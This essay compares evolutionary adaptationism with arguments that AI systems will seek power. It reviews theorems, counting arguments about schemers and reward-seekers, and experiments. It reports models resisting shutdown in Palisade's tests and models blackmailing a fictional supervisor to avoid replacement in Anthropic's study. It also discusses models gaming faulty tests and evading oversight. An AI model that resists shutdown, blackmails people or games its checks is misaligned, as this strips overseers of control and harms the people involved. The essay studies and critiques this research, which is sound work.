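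Bales points out that nobody has shown that an agent must lose anything by breaking the continuity rule. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible result, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be foolish, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays.

He also doubts that developers or competition would remove every violation of the other rules. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet they often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. A circular preference harms an agent only if someone knows about it and is able and willing to exploit it, and fraudsters and armies can exploit consistent agents too. Obeying all the rules in a complicated world may also take more computation than it is worth. Bales concludes that competitive pressure will probably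 push capable systems closer to maximizing expected utility, perhaps mainly in the situations they meet most often. This claim is more modest than Omohundro's and much like Herre's expectation that wasps would come closest to the best sex ratio in the conditions they usually face.

Bales's last and most damaging criticism is that we can't predict anything from the bare claim that a system maximizes expected utility, because we can always invent a utility function that gives the highest value to whatever the system did. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but perhaps it values a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next, and an apple after that.

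A biologist can give the same kind of empty explanation by choosing a measure of fitness that is highest at exactly the wing length they observed, though no one seems to have pointed out the parallel. In both cases, something other than the observed trait or behavior has to restrict the choice of fitness measure or utility function. For utility functions, Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that a capable system's goals will probably be fairly simple. Either approach means no longer trying to predict what an agent will do without knowing anything about its goals.

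Tarsney's main results don't depend on the full theory of expected utility, however. A robot that only ranks the rooms and goes to the best one it can reach will still favor the longer hallway. A robot that prefers to move probability from a worse room to a better one will still choose the hallway that lets it do so. Expected utility matters more for predicting how much risk an agent would take to gain power.

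The requirement that an agent can compare any two prospects is harder to do without. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can break this rule without accepting a sure loss. For example, someone might have no preference between a holiday and a painting, and still have none if the holiday were slightly worse. They might then swap the holiday for the painting, and the painting for the worse holiday. They can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If an AI system had no preference between running for a short time and a long time, the usefulness of survival would give it no reason to resist shutdown.

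### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Gallow found some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to do so.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has. They distinguish taking the means to one's goals from choosing goals for good reasons, which might give someone grounds to keep a goal but is not what Omohundro and Bostrom were relying on.

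In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic made the obvious reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows the wall won't be blue unless she presses it. Southan answers that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, but abandoning it isn't irrational, because the failure comes only when she no longer has the goal.

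Others in the discussion traced the disagreement to how an agent evaluates its future. Let $V_t$ be the value the agent gives to the state $s_t$ at time $t$, according to the goal it has then. It might try to maximize either of these totals:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

An agent that maximizes the total on the left judges the whole future by its present goal, so it presses the button. The total on the right measures each moment by the goal the agent will have then. An agent that maximizes this total has no special reason to keep its goal, and should if possible give itself one that is very easy to satisfy. One participant cited a paper in which Tom Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent resists changes to its goal if it judges the future by its current one.

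Southan says his argument assumes neither total. An agent could look ahead with its present goal and still consider a future failure irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal when the failure happens. He also says the argument is about what rationality requires and doesn't predict what an agent will do.

That makes the paper a much weaker challenge to forecasts about AI. A chess program that plans ahead rejects losing moves without first checking whether winning will still be its goal when the game ends. If it could predict that a change to its code would make it lose games, the same calculation would count against the change. Southan accepts that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, and finds it plausible that developers will build systems that judge the future by their present goals. He objects that rationality alone doesn't guarantee goal preservation. Whether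 a system resists changes to its goals therefore depends on whether its training produces a planner, and of what sort.

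## Trained models: what training selects for and what limits it

Sia, the hallway robot and the chess program all begin with a goal and work out how to achieve it. Developers, by contrast, make language models by training a neural network, a large calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Whether the finished model has a goal, and what that goal is, depends on the training.

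### What reward does to a model

The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, a computer works out whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the score. It then moves all the weights a small step in the better direction and repeats. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage they call pretraining. After that they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. In a simple version, suppose the model took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then received a total reward of $G$. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the update is

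$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the model gave to the action, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The larger the reward, the more likely the model becomes to repeat the action in similar situations.

Unlike mutations, these steps point toward improvement, so training is far more efficient than natural selection. But the formula includes only actions the model has taken. If a model would try some trick once in a million attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never tries it in 100,000 attempts, so training can't reinforce it.

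In 2022 Turner used this mechanism to argue that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose developers reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to the trash, which may just be a habit of grabbing things that look like trash. The robot doesn't need to know about rewards or want them for this to happen. A robot that cares about clearing away trash also has a reason not to press its own reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

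Turner supports this with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people want food, friends and sex, and many use contraception. So we can't infer that a system tries to get something merely because a process selected it for getting that thing. (Nor can we infer that it wants something unrelated. Selection favored people who looked after their children, and most parents still do.)

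One critic replied that a model that seeks reward should outperform one that tries to do the task, because nobody scores tasks perfectly. Suppose 5 of every 100 tests for a coding model are wrong and reject correct programs. A model whose goal is to write correct programs passes 95 tests, while one whose goal is to pass tests can pass all 100, so gradient descent should eventually favor the second. Turner answered that this explains why reward-seeking would be useful but not how training would produce it from a model whose reasoning never involves reward.

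That answer fits Gould and Lewontin's criticism of adaptationism, but Turner has since given up part of it. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that reliably prefers the reward signal to the task. He points out that a model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an easy way to pass, which doesn't show that it is seeking the reward itself.

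### Redirecting an agent

Turner's theorems about optimal policies had little bearing on trained models, and two later papers try to close the gap. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. They require only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that someone could redirect it from one kind of outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the utilities it assigns or the rewards its developers use.

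Suppose a game of Pac-Man ends when a ghost kills the player or when the player reaches a cherry or an apple. An agent that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 heads for the ghost. Swapping the values of death and the cherry sends it to the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple sends it to the apple. So each assignment of values that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival, and no two assignments that lead to death share a partner. More generally, if every assignment that leads to one set of outcomes has $n$ such partners that lead to another set, the agent ends up in the second set under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the assignments that lead to either one.

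The agent doesn't have to be clever, since one that picks an ending at random qualifies, though one that always takes the same action doesn't. But ability matters when the decision-maker is a whole training process and the setting being changed is the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. DQN, an older training method, never produces an agent that leaves the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms has no effect on what the agent does. Suppose a better method does explore, and its agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping those two rewards would then produce an agent that leaves to get the sword.

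Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that work for many tasks. This is a reasonable guess, and it resembles Hammerstein's streetcar theory, in which new mutations gradually remove the genetic constraints on a population. But in both cases, we can't infer which outcome a process will reach from the fact that it could reach more of them. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, like the earlier ones, also counts permutations that no developer would use.

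In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that fit the agent's behavior in training. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit its behavior. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

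Suppose such an agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or continue. Shutdown gives its reward once, while the agent can visit some other states repeatedly. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, $r$ the reward for one of those other states, and $V$ the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. If shutting down is best, then $r_{\text{off}}\ge rV$, so when $V$ is greater than 1, shutdown must have the larger reward. If we swap the two rewards, returning to the other state is worth $r_{\text{off}}V$, which is more than the $r$ now given for shutdown, so the agent continues. The swap doesn't change any reward from training, so the new goal fits the training just as well. With $n$ such states, avoiding shutdown is better under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training.

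For instance, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can stay forever in any room it reaches. A room that takes $k$ steps to reach has $V=0.9^{k-1}/0.1$, which is above 1 for every room within 22 steps. If there are nine such rooms, at least 90% of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Two of the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list matter a great deal. The first is that rewards can't be negative. Designers sometimes give an agent a small negative reward for every step so that it finishes quickly, and an agent trained this way may favor stopping. The second is that the new situation can't lead back to any state from training. This is hard to reconcile with a language model whose training data mentions shutdown many times, and whose developers can train it on the subject directly.

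They also assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is a random draw from those compatible with its training. This is the symmetry assumption again, restricted to those goals. It would be true only if the training method had no inductive bias, meaning a tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

### The dispute over counting arguments

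A larger dispute about the same assumption concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later for their own goals. A report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out an argument that training would tend to produce them. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to perform well for now. More high-scoring models are therefore schemers than not, so, other things being equal, we should expect to get one.

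Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument that is known to fail. A network that has learned a real pattern must give particular answers to questions it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorized its training data can give any answers. There are far more networks that only memorize, so by this argument training should nearly always produce one.

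In one example, researchers trained a network to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to most other problems, but the network still learned to add. Larger networks can represent even more of the bad functions, yet they usually generalize better than small ones.

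Ordinary networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to find such solutions. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than guessing on other data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that did well on both. Ordinary training, starting in the same region, reached a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

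Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent doesn't sample evenly from the solutions that fit the training data, and that we can't treat possibilities as equally likely just because we lack a reason to prefer one. The probabilities we get by doing so also depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as they did with the sheep in Thorstad's Dreamland.

Carlsmith replied that he had never relied on the strict version of the argument. He prefers a looser one, in which many kinds of goals would make a model scheme and we don't know which goals training favors, so we should give scheming serious weight. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. This hardly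 changes our guess about the restaurant. Likewise, Carlsmith says, the discovery that networks don't memorize is evidence about schemers only if someone can name what training favors and show that schemers lack it. If training favors simple solutions, it may even favor schemers, since their goals can be very simple.

Carlsmith is right that scheming doesn't become unlikely just because one counting argument fails. But his restaurant analogy makes counting arguments look stronger than they are. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people eat in them, so their number is indirect evidence about people's tastes. The number of goals someone can imagine isn't similar evidence about which goals gradient descent will produce. The loose counting argument is a reason to keep an open mind about scheming, but it can't support a forecast that most models will scheme.

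Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI system has a goal that we could count separately from its behavior. They compare people who assume it does with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who complained that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, since both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope answer that selection doesn't need to distinguish them, because a frog that behaves the right way in the situations it is likely to meet is aiming at the right things in every sense that matters.

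A goal, like the human chin, may be a unit only in the observer's description. Even so, the two frogs behave differently when someone flicks a pellet past them, and the *CoinRun* agent behaved differently from a coin-seeker when the coin was moved. Developers will put capable systems in unfamiliar situations on purpose, and we can ask what a system will do there without settling whether it has a "true" goal.

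### Inductive bias as a constraint

Inductive bias affects training much as an animal's development affects evolution. Studying how the imaginary animal ran would not have revealed that its limbs could only be all long or all short. Similarly, when two goals earn the same reward, one may still be far easier for a given network to learn.

A short calculation shows how much this matters to the theorems. Suppose that for every compatible goal that favors shutdown there are $n$ that favor going on, and that training is $w$ times as likely to produce any particular one of the latter. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is

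$$\frac{nw}{nw+1}.$$

If nine goals favor going on for every one that doesn't, and training has no bias ($w=1$), the probability of getting a goal that favors going on is 90%. It falls to 31% if training is 20 times less likely to produce each of those nine goals ($w=1/20$), and rises to over 99% if training is 20 times more likely to produce each one ($w=20$). Counting goals gives only $n$, yet people often argue as though any realistic value of $w$ must be reassuring.

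Belrose and Pope give two reasons why the bias works against schemers. First, deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with a schemer's long chains of reasoning. Second, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. The first reason has weakened as developers have trained models to reason in long written sequences, where each step can build on the last. The second is more interesting, but a sign that looks subtle to a person may not be subtle to a network.

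Other biases could make power-seeking more likely. Pretraining data includes many stories about machines that want power, and a model that recognizes itself as a machine may imitate them. Reinforcement learning may reward gathering resources and finishing the job on so many tasks that these become habits, which could persist where no plan requires them, as human curiosity does. Neither route involves the model reasoning that power would serve its goal. Biased mutation can similarly change a trait with little help from selection. So evidence of constraints is a reason not to predict behavior from usefulness alone, but it isn't evidence that models are safe.

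### Selection and prior bias together

In 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, combined the two influences in what he called the behavioral selection model. In this model, an AI system's decisions come from many "cognitive patterns", including motives and simple habits, that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. A forecast has to combine this effect with a sort of prior, which is how likely the pattern was to arise and survive for other reasons, such as simplicity or pretraining, much as a Bayesian combines evidence with prior odds.

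Take the coding model with five faulty tests out of 100. A model that simply wants to do what its developers intended passes 95. At least three other types of model can pass all 100:

- A fitness-seeker wants high reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence through training.
- A schemer wants something further off, such as a world full of paperclips, and passes the tests so that it will still be around to pursue it.
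- A model with a patchwork of motives writes good code in most cases and has a separate habit of giving faulty tests the answer they expect.

All three score the same, so selection doesn't favor any of them and the prior determines which one training produces. The neutral theory in biology is similar, in that mutation and chance determine which of several equally fit variants spreads. No one in either field seems to have made this comparison.

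The motive developers intend is at a disadvantage here, but it may survive, since training never removes everything suboptimal. Developers can also fix the tests, and they can tell the model during training that they only want it to pass the tests for now, so that following instructions earns full reward.

In an older argument about schemers, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) argued that a misaligned model would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals that made it behave well. This is better than the counting argument because it describes how training would preserve such goals. It doesn't explain how they arise, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would last. A schemer has to retain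 the thought that it should stop pursuing reward if a better route to its goal appears. If that thought never affects its behavior in training, it may fade, leaving a model that simply wants reward.

*Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several goals such a model might have. It might aim for reward over a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward. It might aim only for the reinforcement its current action will receive. Or it might aim to keep influencing how the model behaves after release, even if that means getting less reward. These models would behave alike on most training tasks but pose different dangers.

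If a model wants reward on the current episode, its incentive to seek power depends heavily on how long the episode is. If the episode ends after the model has written one program, the model has little use for power that would pay off next year. LeCun's robot is in the same position once it has delivered its coffee. But if the model treats months of work as a single episode, taking control of whatever assigns the reward may be worth the effort. A model that cares only about its current action could hardly take over with that one action. So even when a model seeks something single-mindedly, whether Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is plausible depends on how far ahead the model looks, which results from how developers grouped actions and rewards.

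Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward now should accept, revealing its motive. One that wants lasting influence should decline, because accepting might persuade the developers not to release it. If developers train against every model that accepts, they may select for models that decline for the wrong reason or that have learned to distrust the offer. Redwood Research reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking in current models. But these types are idealizations, and a real model may well be a mixture.

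### Consistent and inconsistent failures

All these types pursue something consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail that way. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and includes a lot of variance if its answers differ each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

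Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the rise isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though this second pattern was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks came closer to the right target on average and scattered less, but the scatter shrank more slowly than the distance between their average and the target.

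They conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and the arithmetic for the programming tasks supports this objection. Suppose a model passes a certain test with probability $p$. Its error is $1-p$, of which $(1-p)^2$ is bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance, so its incoherence on that test is $p$. A model that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99. It would get the same score if it carried out a careful plan to sabotage the program in the other 1% of attempts. A high score means that failures are occasional, not that each one is aimless. The formula for multiple-choice questions is different, but it also compares results across attempts without examining what the model was trying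 to do in any one of them.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments by Hägele and colleagues do not settle the main conclusion. They give one reason themselves. They believe that their tasks had well-chosen targets, and they expect bias to dominate in the case people worry about most, where developers reward the wrong thing and the model is capable enough to learn it. The models they tested were also behind the frontier when their paper appeared.

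Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that systems that steadily optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect to get one without a great deal of effort. This is a counting argument too, and it has the same weakness as the counting argument for schemers. Functions that add correctly are also a tiny fraction of all functions, yet gradient descent finds them because developers reward correct addition. Developers now reward models for completing long tasks, which probably selects for keeping to a goal.

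The measurements are still some evidence against instrumental convergence in these models. The argument is most plausible for an agent that pursues one goal across all its copies and attempts, and these models' failures were not that consistent. Averaging many attempts (ensembling) reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but as Hägele and colleagues note, an agent that acts in the world usually can't undo a step and try again. People who want reliable agents will look for other ways to make them consistent, and if they succeed, inconsistency will provide less protection.

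### Breeders, markets and feral machines

Gradient descent selects among patterns inside one model, but companies and customers also select among models. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this outer competition will favor selfish systems. He says AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection that Lewontin himself set out, because they will differ from one another and people will copy the more successful ones. For example, if one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so they will usually do at least as well, and rivals will copy them. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people, gain influence and make themselves hard to switch off to spread for the same reason. Even if some developers build considerate systems, he expects others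 to outcompete them with less considerate ones.

Hendrycks's argument applies adaptationism to machines directly, unlike the instrumental convergence argument. He defends making predictions without knowing how future systems will work by pointing out that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. But those astronomers could check their predictions against centuries of observations, and nobody has observed a population of advanced AI systems evolving.

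Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Selection has made many breeds meek and obedient because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to build, copy, release and withdraw. A model like GPT-4 doesn't produce its own successor by competing in the wild. AI development also differs from typical Darwinian evolution because engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and because companies borrow ideas from one another, so lineages mix.

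Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then a narrower one, blind selection, to conclude that it produces selfishness. Their criticism is convincing, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't establish that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to kill.

Breeders also select only for what they can see. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that understands the breeder's criteria and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument may be circular. They add that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and responding. But faulty tests could lead a single model to seek reward even if it had no earlier selfishness. And if developers keep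 removing the models that look worst, some of the remaining models may have behaved badly without being noticed.

Neither side puts the disagreement into numbers, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose a selfish type of system spreads $1+s$ times as fast as other types in each generation because it performs better, and that developers detect and withdraw a fraction $d$ of it. Its numbers relative to the others change by a factor of $(1+s)(1-d)$, so it becomes more common only if

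$$d<\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

Selfish systems with a 10% advantage ($s$) still spread if inspection removes less than about 9% of them ($d$) in each generation. Hendrycks expects competition to raise $s$ and make companies careless about $d$. Boudry and Friederich expect designers to respond when they see selfishness. Both expectations are reasonable. Researchers could study how often companies withdraw a profitable system because it behaved badly.

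They agree that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power and money without human supervision, blind selection would favor whatever survived. In 2026 Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a Quillette article discussing a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. These three researchers make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They warn that evolving AI systems could become dangerous well before they are as intelligent as people, as viruses and bacteria are dangerous with no intelligence. Boudry thinks we are further from an ecosystem scenario than they suggest. He also considers natural selection a proven source of selfishness, whereas instrumental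 convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motives are connected.

### Convergent evolution and shared ancestry

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit draws a more hopeful kind of prediction from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have very different ancestors but similar streamlined bodies, because both have to move quickly through water. If some features of minds are useful in the same way, very different AI systems may also develop them, and we could predict those features without knowing the details of each design. Convergent evolution is a real pattern, not merely a plausible story, and it is the closest biological parallel to the instrumental convergence thesis.

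But sharks and dolphins both inherited a backbone with muscles along it, and an animal built that way swims well with a streamlined body and a powerful tail. Jellyfish have lived in the same seas for longer than either and look nothing like them. Even sharks and dolphins haven't converged completely. Sharks beat their tails from side to side, while dolphins beat theirs up and down, because dolphins descend from land mammals whose spines flexed that way. All these animals have to move through water, but how they do it depends on the body each lineage started with.

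Shared ancestry also makes convergence harder to recognize. Biologists count two lineages as independent evidence only if their common ancestor lacked the trait. Most of today's leading language models use similar networks and learned from much of the same text. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow. If models from several companies all tried to protect themselves, each might have learned to do so because survival helps with its task, or they might all have picked up the behavior from the same stories about machines. Researchers could test this by training a model on text without those stories and checking whether it still tried to protect itself.

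## Language models and shutdown: testing the prediction

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, put language models in a position much like the coffee robot's. Each model had to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model was warned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down, so a model that carried on as instructed would never finish.

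*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes Palisade's results for thirteen leading models. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of attempts.

Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade also told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted in 67% of attempts. It resisted in 2% when told that shutting down took priority over any other instruction.

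Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, since Palisade had asked the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also warns against reading much into a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and points out that the stubborn resistance came mostly from one model out of thirteen. A believer in instrumental convergence could answer that the three models that resisted most at first were the three most capable. That is some support for the thesis, but two of them came from the same company, so they are hardly independent cases.

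### Testing a duller explanation

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) asked whether the models simply didn't know which instruction took priority. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through a similar task 1,000 times in each condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a harmless attempt to submit the answers early.

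By this measure, Gemini complied in only 7% of episodes when the instructions didn't mention shutdown, and in 84% when they included a warning to expect a shutdown and allow it. Whenever it failed to comply after this warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the math or at least save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the math, and that complying meant continuing to run the command. Gemini complied all 1,000 times, and did so again when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, which ought to provoke any instinct for self-preservation. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes under each set of instructions.

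As a control, the researchers used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after a model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

A perfect record doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted once in 1,000 episodes on average would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without resisting. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that small changes in wording affect these models so strongly that the experiment can't provide much evidence about whether they want to survive. They don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere.

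The shutdown research began much like the bluebird dispute, with a striking result that fitted a theory and a more ordinary explanation that nobody had tested. But here a second team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, soon ran the missing control, using transcripts Palisade had released to help rebuild the task. They also had thousands of episodes instead of two nests, and each episode started afresh, so a model couldn't get used to the shutdown warning as a bluebird could get used to a stuffed rival. When Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions in their version and found the same thing. Morton and colleagues had not tested their explanation for a similar disagreement.

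Palisade answered that it had never claimed to find a general wish to survive. One of its researchers said Palisade and Nanda agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The researcher also conceded that an example of a behavior doesn't explain it, and that if you search enough, you can find instructions that produce or remove almost any behavior.

The number of setups the experimenters tried therefore matters. Suppose one setup in 100 would produce alarming behavior by accident. A team that tries two setups has about a 2% chance of finding one, while a team that tries 500 is almost certain to. Palisade's researcher recalled that the shutdown result appeared in roughly the second setup they tried, which makes a fluke less likely. Published studies would be easier to judge if they always reported how many setups were tried.

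### Survival, the task or a misunderstanding

The control is limited because it requests a shutdown after the work is done. This tests whether models treat survival as a goal in itself, which instrumental convergence doesn't imply. If the thesis is right, an agent whose only goal was to submit the answers would comply after the last math problem, as Russell's robot would once it had delivered the coffee.

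At least three explanations are possible, and they make different predictions:

| Situation | Strong wish to survive | Shutdown would stop the task | Confusion about the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task | Resists | Resists | May resist |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes first | Resists | Complies if obedience matters more than the task | Complies |
| Shutdown after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies |
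| Shutdown during the task, but another system will finish it | Resists | Complies | May resist |

The experiments in the first three rows count heavily against a strong wish to survive, but they don't distinguish between the other two explanations. The experiment in the fourth row would help to do that. An experimenter could also vary the number of problems left. If a model resists because shutdown would stop its work, it should resist more with 50 problems left than with one.

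Gemini's reasoning contains some evidence of confusion. Under the original instructions, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of noncompliant episodes. After an advance warning, there were far fewer such episodes, but the share that included this possibility rose to 89%. One of the researchers compared Gemini to a player in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game. The player might reasonably suspect that the announcement is another puzzle.

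In an online discussion of the study, one commenter argued that the models weren't confused, but recognized that avoiding shutdown would help with their task. The commenter thought current models care even more about following explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists a particular shutdown because it would stop a particular task, from general instrumental convergence, where training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought that the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, explained everything they had seen.

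The commenter was right that Omohundro and Bostrom were describing narrow resistance. A system that works out in each new task that survival would be useful could be dangerous without any lasting wish to survive. But the researcher had a good practical reason for the distinction, because the problem looks much more manageable if people can remove narrow resistance by telling a system that their right to switch it off comes first. The commenter expected such instructions to work only for the behaviors they mention, leaving a system free to find another harmful way to protect its task.

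The effect of instructions also bears on a theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad examines. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to stop others from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, the theorem implies that it will reliably try to prevent pressing. One premise is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. That premise doesn't seem to hold for GPT-5, whose resistance disappeared when it was told to allow the shutdown, even though the shutdown was no less disruptive to its math. In Russell's terms, the instruction raised the penalty $c$ for interfering.

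### Blackmail, desserts and chimpanzees

In one scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), a Claude model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of trials when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict with their assigned goal. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme scenario, most models took actions that led to a fictional executive's death.

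Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare such studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people thought Washoe had invented a name for it. Researchers recorded impressive examples like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded and counted everything it signed. He found that its trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs, and that it often just repeated signs for food until it got some.

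Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming has similar faults. They say researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, seldom state what would count as evidence, and describe models as though they had human beliefs and desires. They particularly criticize the blackmail scenario because its designers put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of achieving its goal.

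In optimality-model terms, the experiment's designers had shrunk the feasible set. If blackmail is the only way left to achieve a goal, a language model that chooses it may be good at finding the best available option without being especially inclined to blackmail people. Still, the model could have accepted its replacement, so the result is some evidence of how these models weigh a goal against a serious wrong. We can't infer from it how often they would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

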